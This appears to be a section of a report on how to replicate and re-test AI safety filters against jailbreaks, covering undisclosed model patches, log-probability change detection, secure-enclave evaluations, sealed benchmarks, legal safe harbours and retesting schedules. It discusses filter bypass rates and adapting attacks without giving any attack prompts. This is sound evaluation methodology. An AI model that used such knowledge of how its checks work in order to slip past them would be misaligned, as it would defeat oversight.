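Publishing an attack can prompt developers to change their model, which can make a later replication fail. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one attack's success rate against OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the JailbreakBench attack prompts were released in 2024, probably because of safety patches. A replicator who didn't know about the patches might have concluded that the original figures were exaggerated.

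In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) show that outsiders can cheaply detect changes to a model. They send a single letter and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. A statistical test then compares the average probabilities from different times. They checked 189 model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not disclosed. At one model's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14.

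Only 23% of the reachable services on one large platform return these probabilities. The method could also miss a change to a separate safety filter if the change doesn't affect the model's probabilities. To detect a filter change, the replicator can run a fixed set of borderline prompts at the start, middle and end of the test. If the verdicts shift by more than the usual variation between runs, the filter has probably changed.

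Developers could solve most of this problem themselves. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A filter's developer could do the same, treating the filter, its threshold and its instructions as a single version. The developer should also promise to keep the tested version available for a fixed period. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that nobody can replicate research on a closed model after its owner retires it.

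### Closed systems and dangerous prompts

A developer may refuse to hand over its filter, and an evaluator may refuse to reveal prompts that the developer could train on. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run the test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Both sides use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory. Each side checks a signed hash of the software inside before uploading its material. The code runs only after both have approved it. The evaluator then receives the overall results, and the enclave shuts down.

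A pilot used a secure enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and on prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. The enclave's protection is supposed to fail only if the cloud company and the chip maker collude, or if the software or chip has a flaw. Google owned both the model and the cloud in this pilot, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers to keep their prompts hidden from Google. If only overall results leave the enclave, nobody can read individual answers to check the grader. To test a filter, the developer would also have to load it alongside the model.

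Some prompts are too dangerous to publish. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, plans to share such material only with researchers who state their purpose, their institution and how they will protect the data. Recipients must agree not to pass it on, and may get only the smallest subset their research needs. For a replication, someone other than the developer should draw that subset at random, because otherwise the developer could choose the prompts its filter handles best.

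Sealing a test's prompts lets outsiders check that nobody has swapped them. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a medical physics test, generates 1,200 hidden questions from a secret key and publishes a hash that commits its makers to those questions. If the questions leak, the same generators can produce a new set from a new key. A filter test built this way could supply new prompts whenever evaluators need them.

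Cruz and Aji propose that organisers publish the hash of an encrypted archive of test items, and that developers freeze their systems before anyone opens the archive. The hash cannot show that the items are hard. Everything becomes public after the test, except that prompts about weapons should go only to vetted researchers. If the organisers find a scoring error, they disclose it, fix it and rerun every system.

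### Terms of service that forbid attacks

A replicator who attacks a commercial system may be breaking the provider's rules. Monteuuis and colleagues tested only open models because they thought attacking commercial ones would probably violate the providers' terms. Abraham and Bucknall count six of nine developers as restricting outside benchmarking in their terms, but of those six, only Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five have clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it.

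The uncertainty can still deter researchers who might lose their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

The remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testing that follows published rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that it should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and that testers should have to show they followed the rules. Developers can make this promise by contract, without a law. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard version. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith AI research and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. Adoption is voluntary, so anyone repeating a test should get the developer's written permission before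 starting.

### When a patched filter needs a new test

If the hypothetical developer retrains its filter to stop the researcher's four bypasses, rerunning the same 50 prompts can confirm that the fix worked, but calculating a new bound on the bypass rate requires a new batch of prompts.

A patch can also break something that used to work. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research in which new versions of models did better on average but failed on particular cases that older versions had handled. If a patch blocks 3% of harmful prompts that used to get through but lets through another 1% that used to be blocked, the bypass rate still falls by two percentage points. A rerun of 50 old prompts would have only a 39% chance of including at least one that the patch newly lets through.

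Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action after a change. A developer would disclose any change to a component such as a classifier, and update its documentation if responses to a fixed set of prompts drift too far. It would repeat the full evaluation if refusals changed significantly or a new dangerous ability appeared. For a safety filter, disclosure alone is too weak a response to a changed classifier, because even a small move in the threshold can alter both the bypass rate and the false refusal rate. A stricter schedule would be:

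| Event | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
| New hardware or software that should not affect decisions | Rerun of old prompts, comparing each verdict |
| New threshold, instructions, training or underlying model | Rerun, plus fresh batches of harmful and harmless prompts |
| Patch against a known attack | All of the above, plus attempts to adapt that attack to the new version |
| New kind of attack published, filter unchanged | Test with the new attack |

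The last row is necessary because a filter can become less secure without changing. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers plan regular reassessments before deployment, since attackers keep finding new methods. A developer that publishes a block rate should therefore give the test's date and version and say when it will test again.
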